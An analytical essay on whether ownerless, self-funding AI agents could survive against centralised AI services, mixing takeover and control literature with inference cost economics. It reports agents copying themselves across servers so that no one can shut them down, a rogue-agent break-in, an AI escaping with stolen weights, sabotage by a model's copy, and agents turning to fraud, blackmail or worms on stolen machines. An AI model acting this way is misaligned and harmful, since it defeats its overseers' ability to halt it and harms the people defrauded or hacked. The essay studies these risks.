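# Would economically autonomous AI agents be outcompeted by centralised, human-controlled AI services?

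## What an economically autonomous agent is and what it would compete with

An economically autonomous AI agent is an AI system that earns money, holds it and spends it on the computing it needs to keep running, with no human sponsor and nobody directing its work. In most commercial AI, a company runs a model in a data centre that it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet and pay for the answers. Several writers argued in 2026 that autonomous agents are close to feasible. Even if they are, they might not stay in business, since they would have to cover their costs in markets where those companies already sell.

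An economically autonomous agent could be a program with a cryptocurrency wallet that finds small coding jobs on a freelance site, does them, collects the payment and uses it to rent the server it runs on. It would compete with companies that sell the same work from data centres, where thousands of customers share the machines and investors can cover a bad year. If the program's income stays below its bills for long enough, it can no longer pay for its server and stops running.

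### Weights, inference and tokens

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines inference as the process in which an AI system generates outputs from an input, using what it learnt in training. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and companies that sell inference usually charge by the token.

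An agent is a model plus a surrounding program that lets it take actions such as browsing the web, running code, calling other services and keeping notes. The program is small enough to run on a cheap server. The model is the expensive part, and an agent can get access to one in two ways. With hosted inference, the agent buys tokens from a company that runs the model, and never holds the weights. With self-hosting, it runs its own copy of the weights on hardware that it owns, rents or has taken over.

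An agent can host its own model only if it has a copy of the weights. Developers of proprietary models keep the weights private, but anyone may download an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a proprietary model's weights later but cannot undo a release. After release, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or push a fix to every copy. Tse and colleagues add that serving the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing and technical skill. Downloading one therefore doesn't give an agent a working model, let alone one that runs as cheaply as a company's.

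### The self-sovereign agent

Much of the recent discussion takes its terms from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and allocates the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans, makes decisions and acts through digital interfaces without needing a human. The definition combines four properties.

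- Operational independence: the system performs tasks, including using tools and running programs, without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can migrate, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, which makes it hard for any one party to shut it down alone.
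- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing when its environment changes.

An agent with operational independence and resource autonomy is already economically autonomous, even if it runs on a single rented server and the hosting provider can quickly shut it down. If the agent also has persistence, the provider no longer has that power.

Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels. The most useful difference between them is how a human could still stop the agent. At Level 1 the agent is a tool. A sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can halt it by killing the process or revoking its credentials. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds, and its expected income at least covers its spending. It still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to a verified identity, so shutting down that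 one instance disables it, however much money it holds.

At Level 3, the agent can rent new servers, transfer its keys, policies and memory to them, and resume work there. Anyone trying to stop it must shut down copies faster than new ones start. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and deploy them, so a countermeasure that worked once may not work again. Qu and colleagues call this condition "launch-and-detach" and offer no reliable way to shut such an agent down. The remaining measures target the agent's surroundings, such as watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental or freezing its funds where someone has the power to.

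This is a roadmap and not a record of things observed. Qu and colleagues themselves report little evidence that agents can function as independent economic actors over long periods, although they regard the prospect as near-term. The competition with central services bites at Level 2, where the agent must first pay its own way. Levels 3 and 4 presuppose that it has managed this and has money left over for copies. (An agent on hijacked machines could skip the step, since it pays no rent, but it would then be living by theft and not by trade.)

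A "self-sovereign" agent also doesn't have to choose its own goals, despite the name. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue a goal set by the developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and don't change it. The developer may have no further involvement after launch. Qu and colleagues think agents that change their own top-level goals would raise safety problems that are poorly understood.

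### Who controls the agent, and where its model runs

People often conflate control and location when arguing about autonomous agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. Location means whose machines hold the weights and do the computing.

Where a model runs does not determine who controls it. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers so that patient records stay in the building. The model is then outside its developer's data centre, but the hospital's staff control it completely. An agent with its own wallet and no owner could buy every token from one of the largest AI companies. Its model would then run on a centralised service, even though nobody directs the agent's work.

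An agent with a wallet can look independent. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's common misconceptions in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of research and industry claims on AI and cryptocurrency. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running despite tampering, censorship or attempts at shutdown. A wallet provides automation rather than either kind of autonomy. The agent can pay for things without a person approving each payment, but the operators of its servers and models can still turn them off. This automation doesn't require a cryptocurrency, since software can already use conventional payment systems. I take this as a warning about product announcements in particular, where "autonomous" often means only that the software can make payments.

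A human can also keep control, at least for a while, of an agent whose infrastructure is very hard to shut down. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) uses "sovereign" for agents that run on blockchains and on sealed hardware that even the deployer cannot open. A human may still hold the owner keys to such an agent, set its objective and collect the profit. If that person dies or loses the keys, the agent becomes "principal-less", or feral, and carries on trading, with nothing on the blockchain to mark the change. The paper reserves "self-sovereign" for an agent that is its own principal.

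Hu and Fangting's paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it isn't evidence of how such agents would fare. But it highlights two points that the levels leave in the background. First, people can lose control of an agent through neglect, without the agent escaping or anyone deciding to release it. Second, an agent whose income falls short of its running costs goes bankrupt and freezes, but anyone can later revive it by topping up its wallet, provided the infrastructure still exists.

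An agent can also own its earnings to different degrees. Qu and colleagues describe one design in which each copy of an agent keeps its own wallet and all of its revenue. In another, the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can withdraw the funds they need to run. A taxed version falls between the two, with each copy keeping what it needs and passing part of the surplus to the developer. They expect the shared and taxed designs to appear early, because developers profit from them. The first agents to cover their own costs may therefore have developers with a financial interest in them and, under the shared design, control over their funds.

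Three arrangements are enough to frame the competition.

| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who pays for the computing | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled central service | The company, or the developer whose model it runs | The company, from customers' fees and investors' money | The company, which can also restrict access or withdraw a model |
| Autonomous agent that buys hosted inference | The inference company or the model's developer; the agent has no copy | The agent, by the token, plus rent for a small server | The inference company, by refusing service, or the server's host; an agent that can change suppliers may recover |
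| Autonomous agent that carries its own weights | The developer; with an open-weight model, anyone may hold a copy | The agent, for enough hardware to run the whole model | Whoever runs the hardware; no single party once copies run with several hosts |

An agent that buys hosted inference is a customer of the industry it competes with. It pays its supplier's price for every token, so it has to make its profit from how it uses the tokens, by finding clients, choosing jobs and checking the work. An agent that runs its own model weights doesn't need that supplier, but it has to host the model itself, probably with far fewer users to spread the cost of the machines across.

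Qu and colleagues' definition covers both agents that hold their own model weights and agents that do not. In their account, an agent reproduces by sending its code and configuration to a new server, and it can buy inference from services that accept cryptocurrency, so it never needs access to the weights. Other writers mean an agent that holds the weights itself, and a reader who misses the difference can easily mistake an argument about one kind for an argument about the other.

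### Sovereign and rogue agents

In *On the Loose* (September 2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball adopts the four properties but describes persistence as the ability to move weights and the code that runs them between infrastructure providers. Ball's sovereign agent pays for its own computing, and its weights do not sit in any single place where a human could shut it down. In that sense, it has no human owner.

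Ball distinguishes being sovereign from being rogue. A rogue agent does things that the people responsible for it neither know about nor approve. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. An ownerless agent that sells honest bookkeeping and pays its server bill on time would be sovereign but not rogue. Ball thinks some such agents may contribute productively to society, but he also expects capable, badly aligned ones to exist alongside them.

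The distinction matters for competition because crime sometimes has high profit margins. Ball expects, as do Qu and colleagues, that some agents under pressure to earn would drift towards crime. An agent that loses lawful coding work to a data centre might still earn an income illegally.

### What "outcompeted" could mean

In its plainest sense, "outcompeted" means that the agent cannot cover its costs. Ball points out that large language models, unlike most software, cost real money to run, and he regards this as the only limit on their self-replication that is intrinsic to the technology. Qu and colleagues grant that the cost objection is valid for the near term and helps to explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists. But they reply that an agent need not earn money everywhere or all the time. Profit from one narrow line of work, or from occasional good spells, would be enough, and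 falling costs should widen the range of work that pays. The point about narrow or occasional profit seems right, but the point about falling costs is weaker, because cheaper inference also lowers the bills of the companies the agent competes with, and if prices fall in step the agent is no better off.

Agents might also cover their costs and still hold only a small share of the market. Ball suspects that competition among agents will drive the price of online gig work down until it barely covers their running costs. He can imagine a future in which operating independently isn't very profitable and such agents are few, and others in which they spread at enormous scale, and he doesn't claim to know which is likelier. Qu and colleagues hold that gatekeeping by cloud companies, platforms and governments would affect how common self-sovereign agents are but not whether they exist. They add that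 rare things can matter, citing early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). These precedents show that a fringe technology can have large effects, but not that this one will, and they concern harm more than market share.

Economically autonomous agents may never be built, because a developer who could make a profitable agent has an obvious reason to keep the profit and the controls. Qu and colleagues argue that independence can be more profitable in the long run, because an agent that relies on no single platform is less exposed to account suspensions, throttled access and policy changes. That is a good reason to spread an agent over several platforms, but hardly a reason for its developer to give up the wallet. Qu and colleagues themselves expect developers to keep a share of the earnings at first, which suggests that developers have a reason not to give it up.

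Their other answer, which is harder to dismiss, is that some people will release independent agents as open-ended experiments rather than for profit. Ball reports having met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to do this, either as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe. I suspect the lack of a commercial motive will keep most companies from building ownerless agents but won't stop a handful of enthusiasts, whose agents would then have to find paying customers like any other seller.

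## Economic arguments for and against the survival of autonomous agents

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent breaks even only if its expected revenue over a period such as a week covers the costs of inference, outside tools, server rental and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. The condition is correct, but it takes revenue as given. In a market, revenue depends on what other suppliers charge for the same work, and most economic arguments against autonomous agents start from that dependence.

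### Free entry and the price of a copy's work

When an agent earns a profit, its earnings show that its model and tools can do that work profitably, and anyone else with access to the model can start a copy and offer the same service. A human bookkeeper who charges high fees also attracts competitors, but they take years to train and each can serve only so many clients, whereas a new copy of a model starts within minutes and needs no training.

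Under free entry, new suppliers keep joining a market as long as the price exceeds their costs, which pushes the price down. The price settles at the cost of the cheapest supplier that can still take on more work. An agent with higher costs than that loses money on every job, unless customers prefer its work or it has information its rivals lack.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an open-source agent, told to earn as much as it can, covers its computing bill and makes a modest profit. If the returns beat other investments after allowing for risk, people would start huge numbers of these agents. The post gives something vaguely like this about a 35% chance of happening in the next few years.

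One commenter objects that the value of labour is relative. Even if the open-source model is the best on the market, independent copies must compete with copies that companies own. Companies already have business connections, and they get cheaper computing, storage and electricity, largely because many customers share the same machines. A firm can therefore start a new copy for less than an independent agent spends to keep running. This argument depends on the size of the cost difference, but the commenter gives no figures. Even without them, the scenario in the post has a similar weakness, because if high returns tempted people to launch thousands of agents, those agents would compete the returns away.

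Capability is relative in the same way. A program with the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could probably have made its owner rich in 2011, when nothing else came close. A business that relied on it today would lose its customers to competitors using current models. An autonomous agent therefore can't keep relying on a model just because it was profitable last year. If the agent hosts its own model, it has to keep up with models such as Kimi K3, one of the leading open-weight models of 2026, which takes serious engineering to run.

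In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball forecasts that agents will earn "subsistence" income from gig work, while the LessWrong commenter expects them to earn too little even to keep running. The outcome depends on which supplier sets the price. If central services can expand to do all the work that customers want, the price falls to the services' cost and the agents fail. If the services can't expand, because chips are scarce or the jobs are too small to be worth taking, customers still need the agents, so the price has to stay high enough to keep some of them running.

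A chip shortage can also hurt agents, though, because they have to rent the same chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects such agents to "proliferate according to availability of compute" once open-weight models can support them, beyond the control of any proprietary platform (*Into the mist*, 2026). But computing usually goes to whoever pays most for it, and a company that earns more per hour from a chip can outbid an agent that earns less. A commenter on the LessWrong post asks whether a rush of small AI operators is feasible while the large developers are short of computing.

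### A worked example

An autonomous agent could undercut a central service by skipping checks on its work, as in this example with invented numbers. The central service spends $1.00 on inference for a job and $0.40 on checking the result, then adds a 30% markup and charges $1.82. The agent doesn't check the result but pays more to run its model, so its total cost is $1.50. It offers to do the job for $1.65, which saves the customer $0.17 and earns the agent $0.15.

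Then another service enters with the same costs as the existing one. Each can win customers by cutting its price, so the price falls until it is near their cost of $1.40 per job. At that price the agent, whose own cost is $1.50, loses $0.10 on every job. If it has saved $100, it can do a thousand jobs before it runs out of money. The agent would break even if the services kept a margin of about 7% over their costs, which would raise the price to roughly $1.50.

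Margins on AI agents may still be much wider than that. According to the investor Tunguz, vendors aren't yet competing to cut prices, because they can charge as much as the person whose work the agent replaces would cost, though he claims this only for the short term. If he is right, an autonomous agent could undercut the vendors today, but so could a cheap service with a human owner.

In general, if the service spends *i* on inference and *v* on checking, and adds a margin *m*, an agent that spends *a* in total can undercut it when *a* is less than (*i* + *v*)(1 + *m*). Once competition has removed the margin, the agent survives only if *a* − *i*, the extra it pays to run itself, is no greater than *v*, the cost of the checking it avoids. In the example, the agent pays $0.50 more to run itself and avoids $0.40 of checking, so its total cost is $0.10 higher than the service's.

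Cheaper inference can help the agent here, even if everyone's inference costs fall by the same proportion. If they halve, the agent spends $0.75, while the service spends $0.50 on inference and still $0.40 on checking, for a total of $0.90. The agent is then $0.15 cheaper, because the gap in inference costs has shrunk while the cost of checking has stayed the same.

But the agent can easily lose that advantage. The service can drop its own checks, which cuts its cost to $0.50, below the agent's $0.75. Or the customer may care about quality and have to check the agent's output. If this also costs $0.40, the customer will pay the agent $0.40 less than the service, which leaves the agent $0.50 to cover its $0.75 cost. The agent keeps its advantage only where the service has to keep checks that the customer doesn't value, perhaps because the law requires them or because the service is protecting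 its reputation with other customers.

### Costs that an ownerless agent avoids

An agent with a stolen copy of a model doesn't have to earn back the training costs, unlike the company that trained it. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training an AI system, Alice, which escapes by copying its weights to the internet. They doubt the simplest version of the story, in which Alice then outcompetes Alpha, because Alpha starts with between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources.

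They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They estimate that an employee who grew that money at twice the fund's rate would need 13 years to catch up. This figure assumes the employee's capital doubles relative to the fund's every year. A commenter, Hoagy, points out that if the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, catching up would take nearly two centuries.

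But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which are worth far more than the $100 million. Alice likewise has the weights that make Alpha valuable, and could sell them to a rival company, Beta. Xu and Shulman estimate the price as follows.

- A monopoly on the model is worth one to three times the cost of training it. They think investors who see the technology coming will bid up the price of hardware and researchers until much larger returns are impossible.
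- Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the available profit.
- Beta wins between 10% and 50% of the market.

They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. (Multiplying their assumptions together gives $750 billion at the top, so the upper figure looks twice too high.)

Ben Pace objected in the comments that a second seller can destroy much more than half the profit, because the two can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he wasn't sure how this plays out in practice and had found no data in a brief search. Pace's objection is the free-entry argument again, and it applies more strongly to open-weight models, because nobody will pay an agent for weights that anyone can download.

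Stolen weights give an agent an advantage while Alpha is the only legal seller and charges well above its running costs to pay for training. The advantage disappears when another developer or an open-weight release matches the model. Alpha has already spent the trillion dollars and can't recover it by turning customers away, so in a price war it can accept any price above its running costs. A company that hosts open-weight models never paid for the training either. Selling the weights could still give an agent enough cash to run at a loss for many years, but it would be using up its capital, and the sale would have given a large competitor the same model.

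Other commenters reject the comparison of resources altogether. Donald Hobson argues that a company can still own money and equipment on paper while someone else subverts or steals them. Daniel Kokotajlo compares Alice to the conquistadors, a few people who conquered many. These objections may hold for a system capable of fraud and sabotage on that scale. But such a system would win by force, so its success would be little evidence that an agent can support itself by selling its work.

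Kokotajlo also suggests that the copy of Alice still at Alpha might refuse to cooperate, or quietly undermine the company. Guarding against this imposes an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance from keeping an AI system safe and under control. An unrestrained agent avoids the expense of filters, monitoring and refused jobs. Xu and Shulman answer that the tax would have to be very large to overcome Alpha's head start. In a price war, though, the head start matters less than the tax on each job, which should be counted with the cost of checking in the condition above. The agent gains if these controls cost the company more than central computing saves it.

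Kokotajlo raises the extreme case in which no amount of money would make Alpha's copy work fully for Alpha. Companies would then have no reliable product to sell, and the free-entry argument would no longer favour them. Today, however, companies sell a great deal of useful work from models they control imperfectly, although the tax could rise as models become more capable. An ownerless agent still faces part of this problem. Qu and colleagues report that an agent's attempts to improve itself can break things it used to do well. A company employs engineers to catch such faults, while an ownerless agent has to pay for its own tests or lose customers.

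*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which computing makes tasks ever cheaper to automate, but verifying the results remains expensive because it takes human time and experience. In this model, competition drives the price of measurable work towards the cost of the computing behind it. Profit moves to suppliers who can certify a result, prove where it came from or insure the buyer against failure.

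The paper by Catalini and colleagues is theoretical, so it can't establish how large these effects are, but they should depend on the market an agent enters. Where buyers can check the output in seconds, as with a short piece of code, skipping the check saves little, and the supplier with the cheapest computing wins. Where checking is expensive and failure would be costly, buyers want someone to take responsibility for the work, which an agent with no owner and little money can't easily do. Catalini and colleagues expect that when no one can afford to verify the work, companies will deploy unverified systems too, which would remove the agent's saving from skipping checks.

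One of their predictions, that AI will let a single person operate at the scale of a traditional start-up, favours small suppliers because a business would need a smaller organisation. This would help an autonomous agent, but it would also help a person with a laptop, a bank account and a legal identity.

An agent with no shareholders can also accept zero profit. Ball suggests in Hyperdimensional that agents may one day work for very little because the work keeps them in existence. However, competition from new companies pushes the profits of human-owned companies towards zero too. Economists count the ordinary return that investors need as a cost, so "zero profit" in a competitive market means zero beyond that return. The agent's advantage is therefore at most that return, and an agent that rents its server loses part of it, because the rent includes a return for the server's owner.

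If an agent makes no profit on average and its income varies from week to week, a long enough run of bad weeks will eventually use up its savings. In the standard mathematical model, a random walk with no upward drift, this is certain to happen. A company in the same position can ask its investors for more money. Qu and colleagues have their agent keep reserves for bad periods and save a surplus before it can pay for a copy of itself. To last, an agent must usually charge somewhat more than its costs, as a company does. An agent that shares its wallet with its developer may also have to pay an owner's cut.

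### Niches, crime and stolen computing

Competitors take time to enter a market and have to know what to copy, so an agent might live off small opportunities that others haven't noticed or don't want. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Benavides of an AI agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. That business was easy to copy, and if thousands of agents did the same, they would divide readers' attention among far more posts. A niche lasts only if something keeps competitors out, such as a volume of work too small to interest a company or knowledge that others lack.

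A large fleet of agents gains such knowledge faster than a single agent learning from its own experience. Drexler (2019) calculates in *Reframing Superintelligence* that if *N* agents pool what they learn, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time, and each agent's share of the training cost is 1/*N* of the total. If the developer promptly corrects each new error, the chance that a particular agent will encounter a given error is at most about 1/*N*. Drexler's example is Tesla, which was then building around 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't compete with the fleet on performance or safety.

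A lone autonomous agent can learn only from its own experience. It can switch to a better model when one comes out, but so can its competitors. A large family of agents could pool its experience as a company does, but it would first have to survive long enough to become large.

Crime is a more promising niche, because the law keeps respectable companies out. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* worries that honest automated businesses would use up the easy legal opportunities and leave the scams and ransomware untouched. The critic who called labour's value relative replies that cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would corner the criminal market, since they have a company's advantages of scale to a smaller degree, and that governments might even provide criminal models of their own. The claim about governments is purely speculative, but profitable fraud seems likely to attract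 fraudsters who own their agents.

Crime doesn't have free entry in the economist's sense, though, because the risk of prison discourages some human criminals and keeps margins higher for the rest. Prison doesn't deter an agent with no owner. Some criminal opportunities may also be new. Ball gives the example of agents searching public and semi-public data for evidence of people's secrets, which few human blackmailers could do on a large scale. The niche argument is therefore stronger for crime than for lawful work, although it doesn't establish how much an agent could earn from crime.

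Theft of computing power weakens the case against autonomous agents more, because agents that steal it avoid their largest expense. Another commenter on the post cites a laboratory demonstration of a computer worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it infects. The commenter thinks this shifts the balance slightly towards autonomy, and predicts that the first self-replicating worm built on a language model will appear outside the laboratory by July 2027.

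For such an agent, *a* in the condition above falls to the cost of breaking into machines, staying hidden and finding replacements when defenders remove it. This could be less than a company pays for its chips. However, the supply of vulnerable machines that can run a strong model is limited, and human criminals look for the same ones. A worm of this kind might not need customers, in which case its survival would depend on computer security and not on winning sales from data centres.

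### Whether services or agents are more efficient

An older dispute is over whether AI systems that act on their own are more productive than those that don't. Drexler, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2019 that advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", many task-focused systems that together cover everything a general AI could do. One of these services would be to develop new services, so the collection could keep growing.

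Drexler argues that customers pay to get particular tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single task requires every ability. He sees little commercial reason to combine all these abilities in one agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. He expects AI to take over decisions where speed matters, such as those in missile guidance or financial trading. But people have time to think about strategic decisions, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority without losing much to competitors.

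He thinks the desire to create independent agents is so widespread that someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. He names "money-maximizers" among the cases that would be particularly hard to manage.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, takes the opposite view of efficiency. It distinguishes tool AIs, which only provide information for people to act on, from agent AIs, which act for themselves. Its economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. Human help can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, human mistakes, some as trivial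 as a misclick, increasingly decided games from about 2007.

In the worked example, the pressure to drop checks grows as inference gets cheaper. When inference costs $1.00 and checking costs $0.40, dropping the checks saves 29% of the total. If inference falls to $0.10 and checking still costs $0.40, dropping the checks saves 80%.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what experiments to run. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to recognise cases where acting doesn't help. Gwern grants that agents can be harder to build and take much more computing to train, and that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption.

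AI companies have since moved towards Gwern's view of how AI systems would act. They mostly adapt general models to many tasks instead of building a separate system for each, and they are making those models act more independently. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business incentives and user demand. But the agents these companies sell are still products with owners, so Drexler's description of agents as products has held up well.

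An agent can be very good at acting alone and still belong to someone. Gwern's examples, such as trading algorithms, YouTube's recommendation system and military drones, all have owners. A trading firm that automates its trades still keeps the account, the profits and the power to switch the program off. Gwern's argument therefore counts against services in which a person approves every step, but it doesn't favour ownerless agents over owned ones.

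An owner can remove those approvals and still decide what the agent is for. An ownerless agent's only remaining advantages over an owned agent of the same design are that it pays no return to an owner and avoids whatever limits the owner still imposes. Drexler's point about strategic decisions suggests that some of these limits can add little expense. If an agent completes ten thousand jobs a month and its owner spends an hour a month reviewing its budget, the review adds very little to the price of each job.

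## What it costs to carry a model compared with querying a central server

An autonomous agent can afford to pay more than a company for the same inference only if it saves at least the difference by not checking its work. An agent that runs its own copy of a large model usually pays far more, because the hardware costs the same to rent whether it serves one user or hundreds.

### Why one machine serves many users cheaply

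A language model produces its output one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. With a single request, the chips spend most of this time reading, while their arithmetic units sit idle. With batching, the machine reads each weight once and uses it for many requests in the same pass, so the requests share the reading time.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models these costs for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In the simplest case, the whole model fits on one chip and the prompts are short. The chip time needed per token is then the larger of two quantities:

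- reading time: *pN* / *bB*
- arithmetic time: 2*N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *b* the number of requests in the batch, *B* the bytes the chip can read per second and *C* the operations it can do per second. Only the reading time depends on *b*, so doubling the batch halves the cost per token until arithmetic takes as long as reading, after which a larger batch saves nothing. On Nvidia's H100, the chip in most of Erdil's examples, the two times are equal at about 300 requests. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) derives the same pattern for a model's output layer, which scores every possible next token.

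Suppose a small model has 8 billion weights of one byte each. Erdil assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour and reads about 2.5 trillion bytes a second in practice, so one pass through the weights, which generates one token for each user, takes about 3.2 milliseconds. A user would pay about $1.80 per million tokens alone, or about $0.02 if a hundred users shared the chip.

Large models don't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, has 671 billion weights, and an H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least nine H100s even at one byte per weight. The chips must then exchange partial results many times for every token. Erdil finds that for short prompts, the delays from these exchanges limit speed more than memory does. Batching also spreads these delays across requests, because all the requests in a batch wait together.

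DeepSeek-V3 is also a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sections, called experts, that uses only a few of them for each token. This helps a lone user, since the chips read only the experts that the token needs. But a small group of users saves less than the simple formula suggests, because different requests need different experts. Suppose a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token. By Erdil's formula, the chips read about 3% of the expert weights for one request, about 64% for 32 requests together, and nearly all of them for 247. The amount read per request falls by only about a third when the group grows from 1 request to 32, but by seven-eighths when it grows to 247.

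Companies with enough customers can therefore gain by spreading one copy of such a model over many machines, so that each expert receives requests from more users. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) reports that adding machines to a single setup increases each machine's output as well as the total.

### The bill for one agent and for hundreds

Erdil's model estimates the cost of running DeepSeek-V3 for one request at a time and for many. For one request at a time, the fastest arrangement uses 14 H100s and produces 215 tokens a second. At $2 an hour per chip, this costs $28 an hour, or about $36 per million tokens. For 247 requests at a time, the recommended arrangement uses 54 chips and gives each user 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million. Serving a single user therefore costs about 33 times as much per token.

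That ratio slightly overstates the extra cost to a lone user, because Erdil chose the 14-chip arrangement for speed and ignored its cost. Even if nine chips could run the model just as fast, the lone user would still pay about $23 per million tokens.

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for its own service in *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*. Over 24 hours, the service used an average of 226.75 machines with eight chips each, which would cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It produced 168 billion output tokens in that time, so each million output tokens cost about $0.52, including the cost of processing users' input.

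The Decoder reported that each DeepSeek machine generating output produced about 14,800 tokens a second and that each user received 20 to 22 of them, so a machine served roughly 700 users at once. DeepSeek lowered its cost per token by giving each user slower output than in Erdil's example. An agent that works alone may not need 215 tokens a second, but slowing down would not reduce its rent.

Newer hardware has made tokens much cheaper for everyone. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* reports 2026 benchmark results for an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, running on Nvidia's GB300 chips. The benchmark replays real coding-agent sessions. Each request repeats a growing history of earlier work, so the machine reuses most of its previous processing.

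| Model and source | Requests at once | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, modelled by Erdil | 1 | 215 | about $36 |
| DeepSeek-V3, modelled by Erdil | 247 | 116 | $1.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarked by SemiAnalysis | about 2 | 234 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarked by SemiAnalysis | about 80 | 168 | $0.029 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarked by SemiAnalysis | about 415 | 103 | $0.008 |

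The two sets of prices are not comparable because Erdil counts only output tokens, whereas SemiAnalysis divides the cost by all tokens, including the cheap repeated input. Comparisons within each set are sound. In the 2026 benchmark, the cost falls about fourteenfold between 2 requests and 415.

If a coding agent sends 100,000 tokens of history a hundred times during a job, the machine processes about 10 million tokens. At the benchmark's rates, that inference costs $1.10 on a nearly private machine and $0.08 on a crowded one. An agent that hosts the model itself must therefore save about a dollar per job elsewhere to match the company. It might save that much on a job where a person would otherwise spend ten minutes checking the result, but is unlikely to where an automatic test is enough.

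### Idle time, hardware and engineering

All of these figures apply only to a machine that is always busy. A self-hosting agent pays rent by the hour, including the time it spends waiting for a client's reply, a web page or a payment. If it generates tokens only 10% of the time, the $36 in Erdil's example becomes $360. An agent that buys tokens pays nothing for inference while it waits.

Central services also have quiet hours, but having many customers gives them more ways to fill those hours. DeepSeek's load was high during the day and low at night. The company used 278 machines at the peak and moved some of them to research and training when demand fell.

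Companies also pay less for each chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs a very large cloud company $2.31 an hour to buy and run, including electricity. A renter also pays the owner's margin. When Erdil compared chips using rental prices, he assumed that a third of the price was markup, even for customers who rented many chips for a long period. On that assumption, renting costs 50% more than owning.

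The best hardware also comes in large units. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, an older DeepSeek model costs $0.082 per million tokens on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips and $0.59 on H100s, at the same speed for each user. An agent that can find only H100s to rent therefore pays about seven times as much per token, even before counting any losses from small batches. A full rack of the newer GB300s would cost its owner about $166 an hour.

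Engineering skill also matters, at least when a model is new. SemiAnalysis reported that software running DeepSeek's V4 model on AMD's chips became more than a hundred times faster in the 26 days after the model's release. A company with good engineers gets these gains early, but its advantage may not last, because engineers often publish their serving software and an agent can install it later. Erdil describes one widely known technique, speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. In his calculations, it doubles the speed of the largest Llama model at the same cost per token, and providers that don't use it struggle to compete.

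### Ways to close the gap

Batching depends on the number of simultaneous requests, not on how many customers send them. An agent with 247 jobs in progress could fill the 54 chips in Erdil's example by itself and pay the same $1.10 per million tokens. It would have to cover $108 an hour in rent, or nearly $2,600 a day, and keep finding enough work. An agent that could do this would already be running a substantial business, so this route helps successful agents much more than new ones.

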